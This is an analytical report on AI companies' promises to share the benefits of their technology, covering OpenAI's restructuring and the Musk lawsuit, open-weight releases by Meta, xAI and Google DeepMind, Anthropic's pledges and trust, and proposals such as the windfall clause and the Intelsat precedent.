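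- the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them;
- on safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' interests;
- a safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model;
- the company must give the Foundation the research, models and staff it reasonably needs, free of charge;
- the company must keep the Charter published and use its principles;
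- the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission.

The Charter's promise to assist a rival survived in this way. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, had warned that an earlier version of the plan would drop the promise by default.

Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Almost none of the people promised a share by the earlier projects had an official who could enforce the promise. California's memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. But the attorneys general answer to voters in only two American states. California's first condition requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue for Californians.

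The conditions are much stronger on control than on sharing. They do not require OpenAI to offer anything free to the public, publish its research or give away a minimum amount each year. But the Foundation keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board is allowed to give up.

When the deal closed, the boards of the Foundation and the business had almost the same members. Only Zico Kolter, the head of the safety committee, served just on the Foundation's board, and a second director was due to do the same within a year. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, but that episode may be even worse for OpenAI's case. Microsoft offered to hire everyone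 who left, the employees threatened to go, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then lost their seats.

### The old cap and the new stake in numbers

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes and how quickly. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports the 2023 terms as David Schizer, a tax expert who testified for Musk, described them in court. OpenAI first had to pay out $275 billion, including $6.08 billion (2.2 percent) to the nonprofit, and everything after that belonged to the nonprofit. Musk's lawyers put the outside investors' share at $261 billion, slightly less than Schizer's figures imply.

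The comparison below uses Schizer's figures and some simplifying assumptions:

1. OpenAI pays out its whole value on a single day, and has paid nothing before.
2. Until it has paid the first $275 billion, everyone receives money in proportion to their claim.
3. All these claims, including the nonprofit's, grow by 20 percent a year, with no adjustment for inflation.
4. Nobody invests after 2023, the Foundation's stake stays at 26 percent, and the warrant is worth nothing.

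Let V be the company's value in billions of dollars and n the number of annual increases. The nonprofit's share under the old terms is then

0.022 × V, if V is at most 275 × 1.2ⁿ,

V − 269 × 1.2ⁿ, if V is higher.

Under the new terms it is 0.26 × V. All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Value of OpenAI | Old cap, no increases | Old cap, 5 increases (about 2030) | Old cap, 15 increases (about 2040) | New 26 percent stake |
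|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| 500 | 231 | 11 | 11 | 130 |
| 852 | 583 | 183 | 19 | 222 |
| 2,000 | 1,731 | 1,331 | 44 | 520 |
| 5,000 | 4,731 | 4,331 | 857 | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 9,731 | 9,331 | 5,857 | 2,600 |

The old terms would be better for the nonprofit than its new stake if OpenAI is worth more than about $363 billion and the claims have not grown. That threshold rises to $904 billion after five increases in the claims and $5.6 trillion after fifteen. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion at the time of the restructuring. At that value, the old terms would have given the nonprofit $177 billion even after one increase, compared with $130 billion for its new stake.

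This makes the deal look bad for the nonprofit, but the fourth assumption makes the old terms look better than they were. OpenAI raised a lot of money after 2023, and those investors would have wanted their own claims. Another $50 billion at Microsoft's sixfold cap would have added $300 billion in claims and raised each break-even point by about $405 billion. At a value of $500 billion, the new stake would then have been better than the old terms. Without the additional money, though, OpenAI might never have been worth $500 billion.

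The exchange is harder to defend if OpenAI becomes worth $10 trillion. On every timetable in the table, the nonprofit would have received trillions of dollars more under the old terms. The warrant closes part of the gap, but The Information's source, quoted in Obsolete, expected it to provide only "hundreds of billions of dollars" if OpenAI were worth $5 trillion. In the more extreme scenario favored in Obsolete, OpenAI would reach $30.9 trillion, based on an economist's estimates of what AGI could be worth. The nonprofit's 26 percent would then be worth about $8 trillion, but under the 2023 claims the nonprofit would have received almost everything.

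The cap was meant for such outcomes, though they may be unlikely. If AGI made one company richer than any in history, the cap would have sent most of the money to a charity. A 26 percent stake pays more if OpenAI becomes only a very large company. The Foundation also owns the stake already, whereas the excess profits were a distant claim that OpenAI had already weakened once. New share issues can still shrink the stake. In May 2026 OpenAI's representatives valued the stake at close to $200 billion when the whole company was worth $852 billion, which suggests that it had fallen to about 23 percent.

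### The principles of April 2026

On April 26, 2026, the day before the trial of Musk's lawsuit was due to open, OpenAI published five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that the goal was to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible".

OpenAI now treats access to its products as the way to share the benefits. Altman expects people to become better off by using AI backed by a lot of computing power, and says governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can share in the gains. In 2019, OpenAI promised that it would hand over most of the money itself. The principles mention the Foundation's resources only in connection with managing risks.

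Altman does not repeat the promise to assist a rival, although he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" before going further. The Charter, which contains the promise, was still on the company's website in June. That month, OpenAI (2026) based its public policy agenda on the new principles.

The fifth principle lets OpenAI depart from the other four. OpenAI expects to change its positions as it learns more, and promises to be open about when, how and why. That promise improves on the private renegotiation of the cap, but it gives nobody a right to object.

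### Musk v. Altman

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He first sued in February 2024 and brought the federal case that August. He accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust by turning a charity he had funded with $38 million into a business for private gain. He accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, he wanted as much as $134 billion paid to the nonprofit, both men removed and the restructuring undone.

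OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). They said Musk had given his money without conditions and had himself wanted a for-profit company in 2017, provided he controlled it. They also argued that OpenAI could not achieve its mission without investors. Sarah Eddy, one of the lawyers, told The American Lawyer (2026) that they aimed to show that Musk's claim about stealing a charity "turned the truth on its head".

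The defence fits the wording of 2015 fairly well. The founders described what OpenAI would do "as a non-profit", but did not say it would always be one. Their promise to build value for everyone "rather than shareholders" is harder to reconcile with a company about three-quarters owned by shareholders other than the Foundation. Musk was poorly placed to complain about this, because he had asked for most of the shares himself.

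The jury never weighed these arguments. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He said the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment ended the caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

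The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was nonetheless "a substantive one", because it meant Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. His claim goes further than the verdict, which decided that Musk had sued too late but not whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

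Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026)). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a company loosens a promise gradually. In 2019 a donor could see that OpenAI had taken investors, but OpenAI had also promised to give the nonprofit nearly all of the proceeds, so the donor had little reason to sue. By the time the terms were plainly worse, the time limit for challenging the original change had passed. Much of the loosening was also secret, including the size of Microsoft's cap and its second investment. The secrecy helps Musk less than it would help an ordinary member of the public, because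 he knew the founders and followed the company closely. The attorneys general have kept their own right to sue, and California agreed not to object only if the information OpenAI gave it was accurate.

### What people outside the company have received

OpenAI has kept its promise best on access. In most countries, anyone with an internet connection can use ChatGPT for free, and Altman said in October 2025 that it had 800 million weekly users. The company's 2024 claim that "hundreds of millions" used the free version every day was probably an exaggeration, since five months later it reported just over 200 million weekly users. Even so, within three years ChatGPT became one of the most widely used technologies ever released. OpenAI does not offer it in China or Russia, however, so the company has so far excluded well over a billion of the people it promised to benefit.

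OpenAI argues that this is its mission in practice. Its examples from 2024 include farmers in Kenya and India who get cheaper advice through a service built on its models, and a hospital group that uses GPT-4 to simplify consent forms. It says none of this would exist if it had stayed a small laboratory funded by donations. The argument is strong on the question of funding, because $135 million in donations could not have paid for the computers.

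But free access also attracts subscribers and makes ChatGPT the product people know, so OpenAI would have good reason to offer it even without a mission. Unlike GPS, which costs no more to run when more people use it, ChatGPT costs OpenAI money for each answer, and the company can limit or withdraw the free version whenever it likes. Its record on access is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if sharing became expensive.

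OpenAI has kept much less of its promise to publish. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and methods out of the technical report, citing competition as well as safety. Microsoft, meanwhile, had obtained broad rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and could place up to 20 of its engineers inside the company. The reason given for secrecy in the 2016 email was the danger of unscrupulous people with large computers, which does not explain why a paying partner should see what other researchers could not.

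Insiders also saw new models long before the public did. Altman showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates and senior Microsoft staff at a private dinner in August 2022, according to a draft book by Microsoft's chief executive that Heath quotes. OpenAI released it to the public seven months later, after spending part of that time on safety testing. A promise to distribute AI safely must allow for some delay, but the delay still gave Microsoft an early look at a technology its competitors had not seen.

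OpenAI still shares some of its work. In August 2025 it released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone can download and run the two models, but they were less capable than OpenAI's best. The company's motives for open releases have been mixed. In 2022 Sutskever complained to colleagues that it was treating open source as a "side show" and not going far enough to "really hurt" Stability AI, a competitor that gave its models away.

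The Foundation has given away very little compared with its wealth. In *Built to benefit everyone*, its chairman, Taylor (2025), announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI's risks, but did not say when the Foundation would spend the money. The announcement also mentioned an existing $50 million fund for community groups, about 0.04 percent of the stake's value at the time. Luciano-Adams reported in May 2026 that the Foundation had until recently had no full-time employees and had made "scant charitable grants". Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so a slow start is understandable. For comparison, American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets a year, which on $130 billion would be $6.5 billion.

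OpenAI's critics judge it much more harshly than this. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI's nonprofit may be one of the worst-performing in history because of what it gave up, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. Not For Private Gain published a table scoring each version of the plan on the protections it kept or lost. These critics were writing as advocates who wanted the attorneys general to block the deal. They count the lost excess profits at full value and give little weight to the chance that OpenAI would never have earned them. The facts in the table are mostly sound, including that the nonprofit exchanged its right to all profits above the caps for a 26 percent stake and a warrant of unknown value. OpenAI's account is also advocacy, since the company published much of it to answer a lawsuit.

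The dispute is hard to settle because the mission, "benefits all of humanity", doesn't specify an amount, date or method. In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI at least said that it wanted the benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The company changed the statement in later years and also dropped the word "safely" (Fortune, 2026). California now requires OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year showing progress towards the mission, but the company may choose how to measure it.

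## Release and giving promises by Meta, xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Meta, xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made promises that are easier to check than OpenAI's mission, such as publishing a specific model, releasing code within six months, or giving away 80 percent of a fortune.

These promises concern three different things. A company can share a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Anyone who downloads them has a working copy that the developer can't take back. Or the company can run the model on its own computers and let people use it, free or for a fee. It can then refuse some requests, raise the price or end access. Or it can keep the technology and give away some of the money.

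### Meta's open and closed models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for sharing weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter of July 23, 2024. Meta was releasing Llama 3.1, then one of the strongest models anywhere, and Zuckerberg wrote that the company was committed to open-source AI. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it did on Apple's for phones. He also expected open models to be safer because more people could examine them. Meta's business was not selling access to AI, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue.

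The letter did not commit Meta to releasing any particular future model. Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that April that he had not promised to release everything, and that Meta would stop if a change in a model's abilities made release irresponsible. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, he still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible", but wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

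In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model and said only that it might open later versions, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*. On August 10 it made a more definite promise, to open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta published them on October 15, just over nine weeks later, under the name Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that extra safety training lowered the model's score by about one point on an independent performance index, so outsiders got nearly what Meta had promised.

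By then it was no longer Meta's best model. Three days earlier, the company had introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as the company's most capable models. Developers can pay to use Muse Wonder through Meta's service, and subscribers to its coding tool can use the stronger Full version, according to KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*. Meta has not released the weights of either model.

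*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons. The security reason may be sound, but Zuckerberg's 2024 argument also rested on Meta not selling access to AI, and Meta now sells it. Publishing Wonder's weights would let other companies sell the same model for less. Kitson also notes that Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that competitors keeping their most powerful models secret could be dangerous.

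The terms have also tightened. The Llama 3.1 licence required separate permission from Meta only for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, of which there were a handful. In August, Meta released a small model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use, but it wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open. Developers can adapt that model or build it into their software for free, but they must display a label and may not use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026).

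Companies that sell the model as a hosted service need a separate agreement once they pass a revenue threshold. Riley puts that threshold at $20 million over twelve months, and Lambert puts it at $20 million a month across the whole business. Either threshold affects far more companies than the Llama one did. Lambert adds that the conditions extend to the model's outputs, which makes it legally unclear whether developers can use those outputs to train other models. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

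European law may give companies another motive to open their models. Kitson points out that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. This could matter for Glimmer, but it probably doesn't explain the release of Muse Spark Open, because the exemption requires a free and open-source licence and Meta's licence restricts what people may do with the model. Competition better explains that release. According to Lambert, Chinese companies had released more than twenty open-weight models better than the best Western one before that week.

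Zuckerberg also promised in August that "everyone will have free or affordable access to these tools". Paying users would get computing power through an auction, which he said would keep prices as low as possible. An auction usually gives scarce computing power to the highest bidders, so it does not seem to guarantee that the tools stay affordable. He set no price or date, and Meta planned to offer its Wonder-powered personal agent to subscribers first.

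### Musk's dates for Grok

On March 11, 2024, less than two weeks after first suing OpenAI for abandoning its openness, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would publish its Grok model that week, and it did. He later made it a general rule that xAI would publish each version of Grok once the next was fully out.

| Model | What Musk promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | March 11, 2024: "this week" | Released March 17, 2024 |
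| Grok 2 | February 2025: once Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months | Not released by early August 2025 |
| Grok 2, again | Early August 2025: the following week | Released August 23, 2025 |
| Grok 3 | August 23, 2025: in about six months | Apparently not released by late February 2026 |

Musk could delay a release without breaking the rule, because he decided when the newer model was stable. But xAI had launched Grok 4 in July 2025, so by August it was two generations past Grok 2, which it still had not published. Musk said his staff had been busy with emergencies. He did not say that Grok 2 was dangerous, and that argument would have been weak because the model was a year old and other companies had already published better ones.

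xAI also released Grok 2 on more restrictive terms than Grok 1. It released Grok 1 under Apache 2.0, but wrote its own licence for Grok 2, which restricts using the model to train other AI models. A company can therefore weaken a promise to "open source" a model without missing a release date.

Musk kept the first of these promises on time but apparently none of the later ones, including the one due the following week. Three models are too few to establish a pattern. Delays matter more in AI than in most fields, because a model that would have been useful to researchers on the promised date may be obsolete a few months later.

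### AlphaFold 3 and the six-month deadline

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, made its most easily checked release promise under pressure from scientists. Its AlphaFold programs predict the shapes of proteins, which biologists use to understand diseases and design drugs. The company published the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and later allowed commercial use of the weights too. When it described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on May 8, 2024, it withheld both the code and the weights. Researchers could instead use a free website, but only for non-commercial work and, at first, for only ten predictions a day.

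More than a thousand scientists signed a letter protesting that *Nature* had published results nobody could properly test. Within days Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The company released the code on November 11, 2024, just inside the deadline.

The company kept its promise, including the limit to academic use. It published the code under a licence that forbids commercial use. Researchers have to apply for the weights, and the company decides who gets them. Users may not train similar models on the predictions.

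Kohli had said that the company was trying to balance access for scientists against the interests of Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AlphaFold to develop drugs. Google DeepMind had also consulted biosecurity experts before announcing the model. Isomorphic's business explains the ban on commercial use much better than biosecurity does. Biosecurity could justify screening the people who ask for the weights, but a reputable drug company is hardly more dangerous than a university laboratory.

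AlphaFold 3 already worked when Kohli made the promise, so it was easier to keep than one made years in advance. Google DeepMind also had less and less to gain from delay, because other groups were rebuilding the model from the published description. Researchers at MIT released one such model, Boltz-1, in the same month that Google DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code, and they allowed commercial use.

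### The Anthropic founders' 80 percent

Anthropic has not published the weights of its Claude models, and its best-known promise to share concerns money. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that Anthropic would match those donations.

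The percentage makes this pledge firmer than a general wish to benefit humanity. But Amodei named no recipients and no deadline, so the founders could keep it decades from now by giving to causes they choose. It also covers only their personal wealth. Anthropic's investors have promised nothing, whereas OpenAI's old profit cap applied to what the whole company earned for its investors.

Experience with similar pledges is discouraging. In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns against concentrated wealth, examined billionaires who had promised to give away at least half their fortunes. It found that only 8 of the 22 signatories who had died had done so. Some estates may pay out later, and Anthropic's founders have promised a larger fraction of their wealth. But the main difficulty is the same, because donors have a reason to wait as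 long as their shares are rising.

The employees' pledges may be safer, because an employee who has already transferred shares to a charitable fund can't take them back. Anthropic's early job advertisements offered to add three shares for each one an employee donated, for up to half of the employee's grant. As the shares became more valuable, the company reduced its offer to new staff, and later advertisements offered only one share for each one donated, for up to a quarter of the grant.

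### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic's other safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of its directors, and Anthropic promised that they would choose a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic says that directors chosen by the Trust became a majority in April 2026, well before the deadline.

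Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the announcement did not say how large. His criticism is weaker now that the Trust has used its power to appoint directors, but appointing them with the company's agreement is an easy test of that power. Nobody has yet seen what happens when the trustees want something that the largest investors oppose.

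Once a company files with American securities regulators, as Anthropic did in October 2026, investors can sue over false statements about who controls it. This helps investors more than the public, and it would not require the founders to donate anything.

The Trust can replace directors who neglect the company's public purpose. It does not distribute benefits and has no duty to publish models, lower prices or pay anyone.

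### Why one kind of sharing says little about another

| Company | Weights | Access | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, but not Wonder | "Free or affordable" access promised to everyone | $1 billion fund for American communities around its data centres |
| xAI | Grok 1 on time, Grok 2 late | Free and paid versions of Grok | Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012 |
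| Google DeepMind | AlphaFold 3, for approved academics | Free AlphaFold website for non-commercial research | No comparable pledge |
| Anthropic | No Claude models | Free and paid versions, with some models restricted | Founders pledged 80 percent of their wealth |

Anthropic's founders have made the largest specific promise about money from AI, yet the company gives away the least technology. The two are consistent, because the founders' shares are worth more if customers have to pay Anthropic to use Claude, so publishing the weights would probably leave the founders less to donate. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open does not commit the company to sharing any of its profits.

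Each kind of sharing also reaches different people. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents the model as one that people can run at home, but this takes two high-end Apple computers with a combined memory of about a terabyte. Most people who benefit from the weights will do so through companies that host the model or build products with it. People need only a phone to use a finished service, but the developer can exclude whole countries. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. Sharing money could reach people who never use AI, but it would give them no say over the technology.

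### When a company says release is too dangerous

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to roughly fifty organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said its eventual goal was to let all its users safely deploy models of this class.

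Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. These programs try to detect and block dangerous requests.

Neither decision broke a promise, since Anthropic had never promised to release every model to everyone. The decisions show how a developer can have a good reason to share less just as its technology becomes most valuable. A filter works only while the model runs on the developer's computers, because someone who has the weights can remove it and train away the model's tendency to refuse. The developer can't recall the weights if it later finds that it misjudged the risk.

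Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's reasoning for withholding Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it completed the attack in three of ten attempts. This is good evidence that the danger was real, but it doesn't establish how long Anthropic needed to withhold the model or whether fifty organisations was the right number. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often the filters fail and which attacks get past them, and publishing those details would help attackers.

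Anthropic loses sales by pausing general release, so its safety reason is more believable than it would be if the pause made money. But Anthropic can still use its new models for its own research after a 14-day wait, which may put it further ahead of the people waiting for access. Meta's decision to keep Wonder's weights while selling access is harder to interpret, because it would make the same choice for safety or for profit.

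The risk of releasing a model also depends on what people can already download. Muse Spark Open probably added little danger, because Chinese developers had already published models that were better at coding, such as Kimi K3. A company's safety case for keeping a model closed should likewise weaken once equally capable open models exist. If the company still withholds the weights, it probably has another reason.

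Outsiders have just as much trouble checking whether a company has released too much. Meta said that Muse Spark Open met the safety thresholds in the company's own framework and that a full evaluation report would follow. Zuckerberg had said in August that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve such criteria and review whether releases met them. But Meta published the weights before the full report, so outsiders couldn't examine its evidence until it was too late to withdraw the model.

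## Proposals to make AI benefit-sharing promises binding

Most promises AI companies have made so far let the company decide later what it owes. Researchers have proposed fixing the terms early, while nobody knows who will succeed and a generous commitment still costs little.

### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI developers sign contracts to donate a rising share of any extreme profits. Their sample scale for these donations works like income tax brackets. They suggested counting a company's profits as a windfall once they reach 1 percent of the world's economic output in a year, a level they could not find any company in history having reached.

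| Annual profit before tax, as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profit. Even a company whose profit equaled a tenth of world output would owe only about 18 percent of it.

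The clause is cheap to sign early. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that, in 2019, had a 1 percent chance of making profits large enough to trigger the clause by 2060, after which it would owe $488 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the expected cost of signing in 2019 would be about $650 million, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

The temptation to back out would grow as a windfall became more likely. By the same arithmetic, if the company had an even chance of owing that amount every year starting in five years, the commitment would cost about $1.4 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less likely to sign, and called their project time-sensitive. No major AI developer appears to have signed such a commitment.

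Companies might find it easier to sign a binding promise if their competitors sign too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which every competitor promises part of its winnings to good causes. This makes the prize smaller for all of them, so each has less to gain by cutting corners on safety.

If only some companies sign, investors may prefer those that don't. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could donate shares instead of cash, and sell new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim on the profits. This would help signatories raise money, but it would also let them rank the public's claim behind those of any number of later investors.

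### Could anyone enforce the clause?

Each company would sign its contract with a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the public. The distributor could sue if the company didn't pay. In many American courts, a promise to donate to charity can be binding without proof that anyone relied on it. A distributor might therefore avoid the difficulty that Pfizer and BioNTech had with Moderna's pledge. California and New York require some reliance, but O'Keefe and colleagues think the work of setting up the distributor would be enough.

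The 1 percent bracket also has a legal purpose. A company that has made small payments for years would find it hard to argue that it never meant to be bound.

Shareholders might sue to stop a huge donation under a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts should judge the clause by its expected cost at signing, as they do with stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that later earned him more than $5.3 billion. The company was worth $100 million at the time, so the grant would have been absurd if anyone had known the outcome. The comparison is sensible, but no court has tested it on a windfall clause.

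Companies often avoid tax by moving profits to subsidiaries. The clause could prevent the same tactic here by counting the profits of the whole corporate group, wherever it earns them. A signatory would also gain little by selling its AI to a company that hasn't signed, because the sale price would count as profit.

It would be harder to stop a company from spending its profits before it reports them. A developer that put all its revenue into training larger models might become enormously powerful and owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the payments on the company's market value, which is harder to push down without upsetting shareholders. However, the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

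Renegotiation may be an even bigger risk. The parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, and the people meant to benefit would not be parties to this one. A distributor that depended on the company's goodwill might accept less, much as OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its claim to the profits above the cap on investors' returns. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting the public elect some of the people who manage the money, or giving individuals the right to challenge them in court. Those rights would have to be in place before the company makes the profits to prevent the distributor from agreeing to a worse deal.

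### Sharing between countries

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from technologies as important as advanced AI, but they do not try to work out how to deliver the benefits. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things that countries or companies could share, which differ in how easily the provider could take them back.

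| What they share | Examples | What the provider can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for developing AI | Computing power, data, technical training | Cloud computing, but not skills people have learned |
| Access to AI | Lower prices in poorer countries, open models | Hosted services, but not downloaded weights |
| Money | Part of company profits or tax revenue | Future payments |

Some people support sharing because they want faster growth in poorer countries, some because they want those countries to control their own technology, and some because they want to strengthen their own country's alliances. These aims can conflict. A cheap subscription to American AI might help a country grow while leaving it dependent on a supplier that can cut it off. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use this dependence to coerce recipients, and note that those states may see this as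 an advantage.

Recipients are safest with things that nobody can take back, but governments are most reluctant to share those because of the security risks. For example, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would spread access to advanced AI, but concedes that the technology's dangerous uses might keep the partnership from distributing it widely.

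*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Oxford, combines sharing money and technology with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. If recipients had to accept limits to get their share, the bargain would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves each supplier to decide how much to help. A firmer AI agreement would need to state how much each supplier owes and let someone other than the supplier review any refusal to provide it.

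Two members of the Oxford group, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), had earlier explained their distrust of such schemes in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*. They argue that past efforts rarely reduced imbalances of power. For example, poorer countries supplied genetic resources for medical research but usually did not get the resulting products. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect the United States and China to use AI sharing to win influence, as both countries do with foreign aid.

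Self-interest is a good reason to distrust a giver's motives, but it does not always make a promise unreliable. The United States kept GPS free partly because it wanted the world to adopt it. A promise is at risk when the giver no longer needs the recipient. Wiaterek and Snoeij therefore look for countries with bargaining power, such as India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market.

### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

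Another approach is to make the beneficiaries part-owners from the start. The usual precedent is Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. A 1962 US law led to the creation of Comsat, a private company with a mandate to set up the system with other countries. Intelsat began in August 1964 with eleven countries, according to COMSAT (1978).

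Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), members owned the satellites in proportion to their contributions to the estimated $200 million cost, and their votes matched their shares. Comsat started with a 61 percent share and also managed the system.

Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone if enough other members attended. For major decisions, such as the type of satellite, the budget and the charges, it also needed the support of partners with at least 12.5 percent of the votes. The partners together had only 39 percent, so they could not pass anything without Comsat. To avoid deadlock, the 12.5 percent requirement fell to 8.5 percent for some urgent decisions after sixty days.

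New members reduced the existing members' shares, but the agreement capped the newcomers' combined share at 17 percent. Their arrival could therefore reduce Comsat's share from 61 percent to no less than about 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83).

The partners accepted this much American control as a temporary arrangement. The temporary agreement called for recommendations on a permanent agreement by January 1969 and aimed to have the permanent one in force a year later. The Americans could have stalled, since the old terms would last until new ones replaced them. The talks ran late, but governments began signing a permanent agreement in August 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.

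The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) based each member's investment share on how much it used the satellites. Everyone paid the same rate for the same type of service. The agreement also capped any one member's vote on the board at 40 percent, and an international staff gradually replaced Comsat as manager. Comsat's share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s as other countries' traffic grew. Intelsat had 109 members by 1983, and they privatised it in 2001.

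The United States got a global satellite system quickly and largely on its own terms. Its companies also did well, because the interim agreement favoured dividing contracts in proportion to members' shares when bids were comparable. The other members got a working system, part-ownership and eventually more control. Poor countries could use the satellites at the same rates as rich ones, but they had little say because votes depended on money and later on traffic.

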